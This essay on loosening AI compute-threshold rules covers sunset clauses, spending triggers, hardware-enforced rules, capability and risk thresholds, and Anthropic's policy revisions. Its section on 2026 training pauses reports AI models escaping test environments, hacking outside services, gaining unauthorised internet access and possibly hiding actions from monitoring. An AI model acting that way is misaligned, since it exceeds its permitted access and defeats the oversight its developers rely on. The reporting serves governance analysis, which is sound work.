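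Some argue that training compute is becoming less informative and harder to define. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which did better at mathematics and coding partly because it spent longer on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models in those subjects, although its training almost certainly used less compute than Senate Bill 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations.

Counting compute is also awkward. Regulators would have to decide whether failed training runs count, and what to do if a company uses a regulated model to find a better design, then builds an equally dangerous model with much less compute. A company near the threshold would have an incentive to choose the answers that kept it below the threshold.

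Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need changing much less often, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models do and are easier for ordinary legislators to follow. This is a different answer to the problem of permanence, since a rule that goes out of date slowly can last longer before it does much harm.

But a spending trigger doesn't make the rule easier to loosen on evidence. A company stops being covered only when its spending falls below the threshold, or when the legislature or an agency raises the threshold. If nobody raises it, large spenders stay covered, and more companies become covered as their budgets grow. Showing that one model is harmless does not release its developer, whose other models and activities may still be risky. The law could lighten particular duties in response to test results, but that would depend on how the duties are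 written, not on the trigger.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider hybrids, such as a law that covers every developer with at least one model above 10^26 FLOP. Such a law would apply to the whole company, so a developer with several of these models would still be covered if one were exempted.

Companies might divide their spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this trick in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that the trick would be obvious because there are so few frontier developers.

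A harder objection is that a spending threshold could miss a dangerous model from a developer that spends less. Bommasani and colleagues caution against generic company-level thresholds for this reason, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with an influential model. They also worry that such thresholds would cover big companies from other industries that are only trying AI out. The sample clause mostly avoids this because it counts only AI research spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede the problem of smaller developers. They think that if dangerous capabilities spread to many of them, regulating the largest developers would still be necessary but might not be enough.

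### Chips that accept only looser rules

The most unusual mechanism, which is still a proposal, would build the rules into hardware. *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses AI chips with an extra processor that checks what the chip is doing and can block forbidden work. A group of governments would approve changes to the rules by signing software updates.

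In their basic version, each update lasts for a limited time, such as three months. If the governments neither agree on a new one nor extend the old one, the chips lock. A more advanced design would instead put the chips under a stricter set of basic rules. Inaction would therefore tighten the rules, whereas under a sunset clause it would end them. To keep one government from using the threat of a lockout as leverage over the industry, Aarne and Petrie suggest that a majority, or even a single government, could extend the current rules.

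Aarne and Petrie also describe a ratchet that works in the opposite direction from Higgs's, so the rules can only become more permissive. The simplest way to build it is to make updates optional, because chip owners would then install only the ones that gave them more freedom. Aarne and Petrie can imagine using this after a major accident that convinced governments AI was dangerous but left them unsure how dangerous. The chips would at first block all computing jobs above a moderate size, and governments would add exceptions for particular kinds of work over time.

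This kind of ratchet prevents the rules from tightening but doesn't guarantee that they will loosen. If every government has to sign each update, the most cautious one can refuse, and the original ban stays. Governments also could not add a restriction if tests revealed a new danger, or force owners to repair a security flaw. Better algorithms might eventually make even the permitted small jobs dangerous. Aarne and Petrie consider the approach unreasonable in many cases because it is often better to start with permissive rules and tighten them as evidence arrives.

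### What happens if nobody acts

| Device | Default under inaction | Who must act to loosen the rule | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The rule ends | Nobody | Routine renewal, or expiry while the danger remains |
| Mandatory review | The rule stays | The reviewer, then the legislature or agency | Nobody follows the recommendation, or it comes too late |
| Power for an agency to move the number | The rule stays | The agency | Too little expertise, or fear of blame |
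| Rebuttable presumption | The rule stays, unless silence counts as consent | The company, then the regulator | Applications cost too much or the standard is too high |
| Relative threshold | The threshold rises while the largest training runs grow | Nobody | It releases dangerous models because bigger ones exist |
| Developer's spending | The rule stays for large spenders | The legislature or agency, unless the company cuts its spending | It misses dangerous models from cheaper developers |
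| Chips that accept only looser rules | The existing restrictions stay | The governments that approve updates | One government refuses, or a new danger requires tighter rules |

Only the sunset clause and the relative threshold loosen a rule without anyone deciding to, and neither requires evidence from evaluations. The devices that allow loosening based on test results mostly leave the rule in place until someone acts on those results. A legislature that wants loosening to be both likely and based on evidence will therefore have to combine devices.

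### Evidence on expiry and review

The legal scholar Jacob Gersen defended expiry dates in *Temporary Legislation* (2007), arguing that a temporary law lets legislators respond to a newly recognised risk before they know much about it and decide again when they know more. Lawmakers who set compute thresholds are in a similar position, provided that somebody produces that knowledge in the meantime.

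The US Congress has made some laws with expiry dates permanent and let others lapse. Sixteen surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act of 2001 had an expiry date, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. The federal ban on assault weapons began in 1994 with a ten-year limit and lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. Two famous cases can't show which outcome is more common.

The renewal rate matters a great deal. If a rule comes up for renewal every five years and the legislature renews it with probability r each time, its average life is:

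L = 5 ÷ (1 − r) years

At a renewal rate of 50 per cent, the rule lasts ten years on average. At 90 per cent, it lasts fifty and has about a two-in-three chance of surviving its first four expiry dates. So even a sunset clause written in good faith does little if renewal is nearly automatic. But a high renewal rate does not prove that the clause has failed, because legislators may renew a rule that still works. Judging sunset clauses would require knowing how often legislators renewed rules that the evidence no longer supported.

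Some evidence supports periodic reviews, though it comes mostly from the agencies that conduct them. Bennear and Wiener surveyed US agencies in 2021 for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that every agency said periodic reviews had improved its rules at least some of the time, and that improvement was more likely where the underlying science or technology was changing. Agencies were also more likely to carry out a review if they had a clear interval, such as "at least every X years", which supports writing a review date into a compute law. The survey does not show that reviews lead to looser rules, since an agency may count a stricter rule as an improvement.

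In *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (2010), McCray, Oye and Petersen searched US environmental, health and safety regulation and found only a handful of programmes that had committed in advance both to re-examine their rules and to pay for new evidence for those reviews. A compute law with a review date but no budget for evaluations would meet only one of those conditions, and its reviewers might have little new evidence.

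### Routine renewal and lobbying

Critics of sunset clauses say that renewal becomes a formality. For example, the US Congress created a tax credit for corporate research in 1981 as a temporary measure, renewed it repeatedly, and made it permanent in 2015.

A second complaint is that expiry dates attract lobbyists, because everyone knows when the next decision is due and legislators can collect favours each time. Rebecca Kysar made this argument about temporary tax provisions in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006).

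The tax example probably doesn't fully apply to compute rules, because companies that receive a tax credit lobby to renew it, while companies under a costly compute rule would mostly lobby to let it lapse. That lobbying would make routine renewal less likely, but it could also end the rule before anyone had done the tests. A defender of sunset clauses can reply that companies also lobby against permanent laws, and that a known expiry date at least gives safety researchers and the public time to prepare their own case. This is fair, although AI companies would usually have more money to spend on lobbying.

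Legislators can make it harder to renew rules as a formality by requiring new evidence. Suppose the heavy duties in a compute law expired after three years unless the regulator published a finding, based on evaluations, that models in the covered range still posed a serious risk. The heavy duties would continue if the evaluations clearly showed danger and end if the results were clearly reassuring. Reporting duties would continue either way, so the regulator would keep receiving information.

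If the tests were inconclusive, the duties would also end, because the regulator would have failed to make its case. A more cautious legislature could require a finding of safety before the duties expired, but inconclusive tests would then keep them in place, possibly for as long as nobody could rule out the danger.

The regulator would also need enough time to prepare. Winter and Bullock expect that recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and designing flexible legal powers will take years. A new agency whose first rules expired after only three years might spend most of that time getting ready to run the tests.

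## The case that rules are dropped before the evidence is in

A sunset clause can end a rule while its regulator is still hiring testers. Some safety researchers and campaigners expect restraints on AI to end too early even without such a clause. They think competition, lobbying or a change of government will end them while the tests are incomplete or their results unclear.

Compute laws are too new to settle the matter, although Trump's revocation of Biden's order and the veto of California's Senate Bill 1047 fit the pattern. AI companies' own safety policies are the best test case so far, because the companies have been writing and revising them since 2023, often with published reasons. But a company can change a policy far more easily than a legislature can change a law.

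### How a restraint loses its support

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise better than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a compute rule costs five companies $100 million a year each and gives 300 million people extra safety worth $5 a year each. The rule is worth $1.5 billion a year and costs $500 million. But each company could sensibly spend tens of millions to get rid of it, while no citizen would spend more than $5 to defend it, and most would leave that to others.

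In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects AI companies to use this advantage. (He is not Matthew Barnett, who fears an indefinite pause.) The companies' leaders believe in the benefits of advanced AI and stand to gain enormously from it, so he expects them to lobby against restraint as they already lobby against regulation. They may also use their own AI systems to influence public opinion.

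Foreign competition gives companies a better argument than their own profits, because a legislator who doesn't care whether a firm loses money may still care whether another country takes the lead. Foreign governments can also apply pressure. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Trump warned the EU would pay "a very big price" after the European Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a separate digital law.

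Each relaxation makes the next one easier. Once one company or country loosens its rules, those that stay strict fall further behind, and their own lobbyists can cite the precedent. The public also gets used to the technology. Peter Barnett expects businesses, armies and private users to come to depend on AI, while investors build data centres assuming that progress will continue. If AI spreads before a ban is imposed, people's attachment to the status quo makes the ban harder to introduce, though it would help prolong an existing one.

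Olson's theory explains who will lobby harder, but the side that lobbies harder doesn't always win. Governments do pass costly rules that industries oppose, often after an accident makes a danger spread across many people feel personal. The theory gives reason to expect constant pressure to loosen compute rules, but it is much less useful for predicting how quickly governments would do so.

### When a government can no longer act

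Peter Barnett argues that dropping a rule too early would have some consequences that a later government could not reverse. He has in mind a system that bans training above a compute threshold, gathers AI chips into monitored data centres and lets countries inspect each other. This system works only while training a dangerous model takes a large cluster of chips that somebody can find.

He describes fifteen developments that could make such a system unworkable. He rates four as reversible, including the political influence of AI companies; six as difficult to reverse, including the spread of chips to places nobody tracks; and five as almost impossible to reverse, including continued algorithmic progress and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model. A new government could resist lobbying by AI companies and still be unable to do anything about what they had built in the meantime.

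Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a handful can run it. The files of a leading open model total about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy has been deleted. So once a dangerous model exists, the authorities have to watch small clusters as well as large ones.

Better algorithms cause the same problem more gradually. Peter Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. After three years, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 3.7 × 10^24 operations at the slow rate and 4.6 × 10^20 at the fast one. A single A100 chip could perform 4.6 × 10^20 operations in about two and a half weeks. Nobody knows whether the fast rate could last three years, but a ban would stay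 enforceable for much longer at the slow rate.

He also thinks the option may disappear without visible warning, so he wants governments to act early. His argument is hard to test because a lack of alarming signs doesn't count against it. His immediate proposals are fairly mild, though, and include tracking chips, requiring companies to report capabilities and incidents, and starting talks between the United States and China. He accepts that the monitoring he describes matters less to governments that rely on liability or company reporting, so his claim about irreversibility applies mainly to bans.

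Matthew Barnett and Peter Barnett disagree less than they seem to. Matthew Barnett fears that no government will dare to end a pause, while Peter Barnett fears that governments will want a pause only when it is too late to impose one. Peter Barnett also concedes that a restraint lasting more than a few months would probably require restrictions on AI research itself, which is the kind of expansion Hanson warns about.

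### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, the company promised to apply specified safeguards if a model reached a specified level of dangerous capability. If the safeguards weren't ready, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

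Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without that promise. It separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against people using Claude to make chemical or biological weapons. Security good enough to stop state-backed thieves is now a recommendation for the industry.

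Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until it can too. Neither promise applies if even one competitor has such a model but can't make the argument. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it also remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

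Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change: evaluations had proved much more ambiguous than it expected, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. The policy adds that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

The first reason is the most relevant to the fragility argument. Anthropic's models had begun to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The tests didn't show that the risk was high either, and a long laboratory trial left the question open. Anthropic therefore dropped its pledge while the evidence was becoming less reassuring. It also acted before any rival had forced it to, since its policy states that the race Anthropic fears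 "has not yet arisen".

Another justification, reported by Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, is that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Crossing one could trigger very expensive safeguards or a halt. Any rule that attaches a heavy penalty to a test result creates this incentive, especially when the company runs the test itself.

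Williams and Freund, writing on the blog of the research centre GovAI, disliked the change at first. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they regretted losing the signal of a real pause, which might have pushed governments to act. They changed their minds partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. In their view, an honest statement of limits is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep, and the new policy also requires regular public reports on overall risk. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

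In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments and will now rely on arguments it finds reasonable. People also disagree about how firm Anthropic's old pledge to delay "if needed" was. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds it odd to read the pledge as meaning only if everyone else delays too.

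Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0, though he would have the world pause if it were up to him. The two are compatible, since a company that paused alone would fall behind in a way it wouldn't if everyone paused. But they show that even someone who wants restraint may help remove it when it binds only his own company.

Anthropic gave up a promise about future models but kept the safeguards it had already built. People could cite those safeguards as evidence that rules become permanent, or the abandoned promise as evidence that they collapse.

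### Clauses about competitors

Anthropic's pledge allowed exceptions before 2026. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer reached one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would also press the US government to regulate. Under version 3.0, Anthropic instead starts with weaker commitments and adds stronger ones if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

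Other developers have similar clauses. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework is less specific. It presents some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and says that the company's adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt them too.

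These clauses could let one company's carelessness loosen safeguards across the industry. If a developer releases a dangerous model with no protection, a second company can argue that its own lightly protected model adds little to the existing danger, and a third can make the same argument by pointing to the first two. Even if each claim were true when made, the industry would end up with much weaker safeguards than before. OpenAI's promise to remain stricter than its rival limits this decline, but the promise requires less as the rival's standards fall.

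Competition can also raise standards. If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at a similar cost, Anthropic says it will make a significant effort to match it. But it doesn't promise to delay a model to do this, so improvements that take little time or money are more likely to spread this way than those that take a lot.

### The pauses of 2026

Both companies did stop some work in the summer of 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could restart. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks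 on its latest models intended for release.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company strengthened the barriers around its research systems and expanded its monitoring during those two weeks. The new monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. When OpenAI published this account on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs about how the models behaved.

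A second pause began in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October, 11 days after stopping. Before restarting, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws and tightened its network restrictions.

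Outsiders could check little of this. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

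Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the work it paused after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company halted outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, briefly halted its own, and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It resumed testing after adding a program that detects and blocks escape attempts and asking its partners to follow stricter practices. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had also resumed, but some high-risk environments remained suspended pending manual review or a better detector. Anthropic was planning an independent review with METR.

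The forum post *Anthropic has some alignment problems* says Anthropic's training pause is smaller than OpenAI's. But Anthropic also halted its evaluations, which may matter more here because evaluations are supposed to supply the evidence for loosening a rule. When the tests become dangerous, a precaution can stop the tests that would show whether it is still needed.

The pauses count against the simplest version of the fragility argument. Two fierce competitors stopped valuable work though no law required it, and Anthropic did so after removing its pledge. OpenAI has made a new promise to slow or stop development of systems it can't sufficiently safeguard, and cites its summer pause as an example of keeping it.

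But the companies resumed because they had built better containment. Nobody had ruled out the dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI's agents had just demonstrated some of them again. Each company also decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough. The pauses were short, as we would expect from Bostrom's argument that a leader's rivals catch up. We can't tell from them what either company would do if making a model safe took two years instead of two weeks.

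### Pledges and statutes

Those who fear permanent rules can fairly reply that voluntary pledges are the easiest restraints to drop, so what happens to them is weak evidence of what will happen to laws. Anthropic can change its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) without a vote in any legislature. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can propose a change, and the board can approve it after consulting the trust that helps oversee the company. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, was the fifth version in less than five months.

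Corporate pledges also lack most of the forces that keep laws in place. An official who exempts a model risks blame and gains little, so he tends to refuse, whereas a company that relaxes its own rule risks blame but keeps the profits. Friedman's argument about cautious officials and Higgs's ratchet therefore predict little about these pledges, and Anthropic's decision does not refute them.

The reply is weaker against the reason Anthropic gave, because the fear of losing to a careless rival also applies between countries. A law that covers every developer in a country removes that fear about domestic rivals, so a company could support the law after abandoning an identical pledge. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's own logic should lead it to campaign harder for regulation. But a national government cannot bind foreign developers, just as Anthropic could not bind OpenAI, and its legislators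 will hear the same argument about falling behind.

A rule can also stay in law but go unenforced. The European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. Researchers and campaigners wrote to its leaders beforehand, urging them to use the new powers with confidence. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years, and that only about 35 people at the AI Office worked on enforcement. If the Commission never used its powers, companies could neglect their duties without much risk, but someone counting repeals would still record the rule as permanent.

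## Proposals to set strictness by evaluation results

The pledge that Anthropic gave up in 2026 depended on what its models could do, regardless of how much compute was used to train them. Supporters of the fourth view want laws to work similarly, with compute as a first filter and test results determining how strict the rules are. A reassuring result would then loosen the rules without a campaign or an expiry date.

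Under these proposals, evaluators test any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, such as 10^26 FLOP. They compare the result with a limit set in advance, and the result determines the developer's duties. They test the model again after a certain time or a certain improvement in it, because better tools or further training can give it abilities it lacked at the first test.

Heim and Koessler think the AI Act can already work like this, if its codes of practice vary the duties above the threshold according to evaluation results.

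In a rule that sets strictness by evaluation results, the provisions for tightening are easier to write than those for loosening. To allow loosening, legislators must specify which result lowers the duties, who decides whether a model has achieved it, and how soon the change takes effect.

### If-then commitments

Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes the basic form of these proposals. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer delays release or further development until certain safeguards are in place. His main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. His hypothetical novice has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The safeguards apply if the model would give that person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 per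 cent. The developer could then release the model only if a determined person would reliably fail to get that advice from it, and could store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

Nobody can run the ideal test, in which novices would try to build a real weapon, some with the model's help and some without. Testers can give volunteers similar laboratory tasks with harmless materials, but that is slow and expensive. In 2024 most testers asked models questions that were strictly easier than advising on a weapon. A model that fails them is probably far from the dangerous capability, but one that passes is not necessarily close. Karnofsky suggests that developers could apply the safeguards once a model seems close to that capability, which leaves a margin for error.

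Because of that margin, some models will have safeguards they don't need. A developer could use the slow laboratory test to show that a model doesn't need its safeguards and then remove them, but Karnofsky does not include such a step. The step might not help often, since Anthropic's laboratory trial was inconclusive. Karnofsky thinks it will probably never be possible to rule out such a capability completely, so a developer that had to do so before removing the safeguards would keep them indefinitely.

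Still, there is less need to loosen an if-then commitment than a compute rule, because the commitment requires special safeguards only after a model produces a worrying result. A precautionary compute rule requires them from the start and leaves it to the developer to get them lifted.

Capability thresholds are the most common approach in AI companies' own safety frameworks, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The first version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, graded risks as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below after safeguards were added, and could develop it further only if it scored high or below. The company could therefore bring a model back under the limit by improving its safeguards, without showing that the model lacked the underlying ability, a route the European exemption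 does not offer.

Some frameworks are vague about when models will be retested. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company a score of zero for evaluation frequency because its framework sets no interval in time or computing power. The company wrote only that it typically repeats evaluations as a model nears or completes training.

Companies can also loosen a framework by rewriting it. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments across 12 revisions of such frameworks. Three-quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. The companies' own accounts of the revisions did not identify 64 per cent of the material changes by a strict standard, or 30 per cent by a lenient one. An AI system did the first round of coding, and Zhu counted any change that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as a weakening, so the three-quarters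 figure may be somewhat high. The study doesn't establish whether test results justified the changes, and readers can't find out why a commitment changed if they don't know that it did.

Karnofsky expects voluntary commitments to fall short in the long run and wants outside auditors and regulation to follow. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes one possible next step, in which regulators would use independent tests to decide whether to authorise the release of potentially high-risk models. If the tests did not show that a model and its safeguards were acceptably safe, regulators could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

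Under this system, a company knows who can lift the restriction and what lifting it involves. But unless the law defines "acceptably safe", the company faces the open-ended wait that Matthew Barnett warns about.

### Limits on risk

Capability tests don't account for safeguards outside the model that limit the harm it can do. Karnofsky notes that tight controls on materials and technologies such as DNA synthesis might make biological weapons infeasible even for people with expert advice. A model with dangerous biological knowledge could then do much less harm, but a rule based on capability would be just as strict as before.

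*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses risk thresholds, which limit the estimated probability and severity of harm and could take such changes into account. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a member of the public's annual risk of death from a plant unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

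Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator allows a 0.01% chance per year that a model enables a catastrophic biological attack. Suppose also that twenty people a year might attempt one, and that free use of the model would raise each person's chance of success by 0.01 percentage points.

Risk without safeguards: 20 × 0.0001 = 0.002, or 1 in 500

The developer must therefore cut the risk by 95 per cent, for instance by blocking that share of the attackers' requests. If suppliers of synthetic DNA later screen their customers and halve the attackers' chances, the risk without safeguards falls to 1 in 1,000, and blocking 90 per cent of requests is enough. The regulator can then relax the safeguards even though the model has not changed.

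The method is weak because its answer depends on numbers nobody knows well. With 200 would-be attackers instead of 20, the developer would have to block 99.5 per cent. Koessler and colleagues accept that risk estimates for AI are still highly unreliable, and that a risk threshold gives companies a reason to produce artificially low ones. They recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out how a model could cause harm. From that, it would identify the capability at which the risk becomes too high and the safeguards that would bring it back down.

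When a risk threshold is used directly, a company compares its risk estimate with the threshold at each major decision, such as starting a large training run or releasing a model. If the estimate is too high, the company adds safety measures and estimates again. The same comparison could justify removing a measure when the estimate falls, and Koessler and colleagues claim that risk thresholds help to avoid locking in premature safety measures. They consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set the threshold. For now, though, they want it to inform decisions without determining them, so a company with an estimate below the threshold could argue for lighter duties but would not be entitled to them.

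The method is useful even to someone who distrusts the estimates, because it requires both sides to state where they disagree. Two officials may agree about what a model can do but differ tenfold in their estimates of how many people would misuse it. When officials set a capability threshold instead, that disagreement affects where they set it but isn't stated.

### One score from many benchmarks

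The AI Act's strict tier is meant for models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests a way to measure these capabilities directly. The European Commission's research service published it as outside advice, not as Commission policy.

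They ran 33 models on four public benchmarks and combined the results by principal components analysis. This technique looks for the weighted sum of the results along which the models differ most. Models that do well in science also tend to do well in mathematics and programming, so the weighted sum serves as a rough measure of general ability. In their data it accounts for 69 per cent of the variation between models. With rounded weights, the formula is:

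Score = 2.60K + 3.27S + 2.30M + 1.98P − 5.25

K is the share of questions a model answers correctly on a test of broad knowledge, S on very hard science questions, M on competition mathematics and P on short programming tasks. The regulator then picks a reference model, and any model that scores at least as high counts as having high-impact capabilities. The study uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99, as an example.

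With that reference, nine of the 33 models fall in the strict tier. Llama 3.1 405B exceeds the EU's compute threshold but scores 0.52, so it would fall outside the tier. The smaller o1-mini, which a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would almost certainly have missed, scores 2.53 and would be included.

Developers would test models in stages to save money. A model that scored below 65 per cent on the knowledge test would need no further testing, and the most expensive tests, of longer programming and engineering work, would come last.

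Hobbhahn and colleagues are unusually explicit about how the rules would loosen. They recommend updating the benchmarks and the threshold every six months, and they expect older models to leave the strict tier as the threshold rises. If the regulator replaced GPT-4o with the stronger o1-preview as the model that sets the threshold, seven of the nine models would leave that tier at once.

This is a relative threshold that uses test results instead of compute. It fits the wording of the AI Act, but it has the same weakness as other relative thresholds, because nobody would have tested the seven models for anything dangerous.

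A companion study from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, proposes combining a general capability threshold with benchmarks for specific dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Only models above the threshold, or models meant for high-risk uses, would have to take the more rigorous and costly safety tests. The general capability score would then replace compute as the initial filter, and the safety test results could determine which duties apply.

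Developers normally want high scores, but they would have a reason to want low ones if low scores brought lighter rules. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid developers to train a model on the test questions, whether to raise or lower its score, and would use the regulator's own result if it were substantially higher than the developer's. They also think a company would be embarrassed to publish poor results for a product it is trying to sell. That is probably true of a leading company, but less so of one that sells to specialists who run their own tests.

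Honest mistakes in testing can put a model in the wrong tier, just as cheating can. In the trial, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 finished third from last, below much older and weaker models, because it repeatedly reached its text limit before giving an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues noticed the fault and warned of possible others. A regulator relying on the raw score would have placed one of the strongest models of early 2025 in the lightest tier.

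Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants the United States to adopt a definition based on capabilities too. Congress would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that evaluates AI models, to develop the definition in consultation with industry and update it regularly. It would cover capabilities relevant to the dangers these laws address, such as mass casualties, so it would suit these laws better than a score for general ability.

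Maldonado leaves the rest to the agency, naming no test, no result that would remove a model from the strict category and no deadline for updates. She does want that category to stay relatively small. A regulator could keep it small by removing models that evidence shows are harmless, or by removing the weakest models as better ones appear, which would not depend on evidence about danger.

### Buffers that rise and fall

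*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes rules for the models that AI companies use internally, similar to the capital rules for banks. Banks must hold capital to absorb losses. Basel III, an international agreement reached after the 2008 financial crisis, added a buffer that regulators can raise when lending grows unusually fast and release when conditions change. In place of capital, AI companies would have to provide safeguards such as isolation from networks, limits on tools and users, and independent audits.

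A government coordinator would set safeguards for the whole industry according to an index of how fast the most advanced models were improving, tightening them when progress sped up and relaxing them when it slowed. The coordinator could depart from the index but would have to explain the decision publicly.

Slower progress gives evaluators time to study the models they have and strengthen defences, so the rule needs less margin for surprises, even though existing models are no safer. If progress stays fast, this part of the rule never loosens, even if no test finds a problem. Mehta also argues that rules which visibly relax in calm periods are more likely to survive a change of government than rules that only tighten. This is plausible, but Mehta gives no examples.

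The safeguards would also vary from model to model, and here test results matter more. Mehta first estimates how much damage a model could do if it went wrong:

Compute at risk = C × A × R

C is the model's training compute. A is its autonomy and R is its reach, each on a scale from 0 to 1 relative to the highest level in the industry. The two other measures are the number of hours experts have spent attacking the model and how consistently it behaves safely under pressure.

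Mehta's example is a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, with an autonomy of 0.70 and a reach of 0.15. Multiplying these gives 3.15 × 10^25, which is below the strictest tier's threshold of 5 × 10^25. But the company has disclosed too little for anyone to be sure of these figures, and autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and reach as high as 0.25. The coordinator uses the high figures, gets 6.4 × 10^25 and puts the model in the strictest tier.

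The company could change this by supplying information. If it proved that the reach was 0.15, the figure would fall to about 3.8 × 10^25, below the line, even if autonomy remained in doubt. Proof about autonomy alone would leave the figure at 5.25 × 10^25, just above the line. A company that wants lighter duties therefore has a reason to disclose more, whereas under a plain compute threshold disclosure would not change its duties.

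Testing hours work in a similar way. Evaluators have spent 1,680 hours on the example model, but Mehta discounts hours by people who work for the developer or have limited access, which leaves 588 of the 1,000 that the strictest tier requires. The developer's own team would need about 1,370 more hours to close the gap. A national AI safety institute would need 1,030 with the restricted access it has in the example but only 412 with full access, so a developer could meet the requirement sooner by giving outside evaluators full access.

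The model also scores 0.62 for consistent safe behaviour, below the required 0.75, and more hours of testing would not raise it to that level. It has to go through a period of independent evaluation before the coordinator reconsiders its tier.

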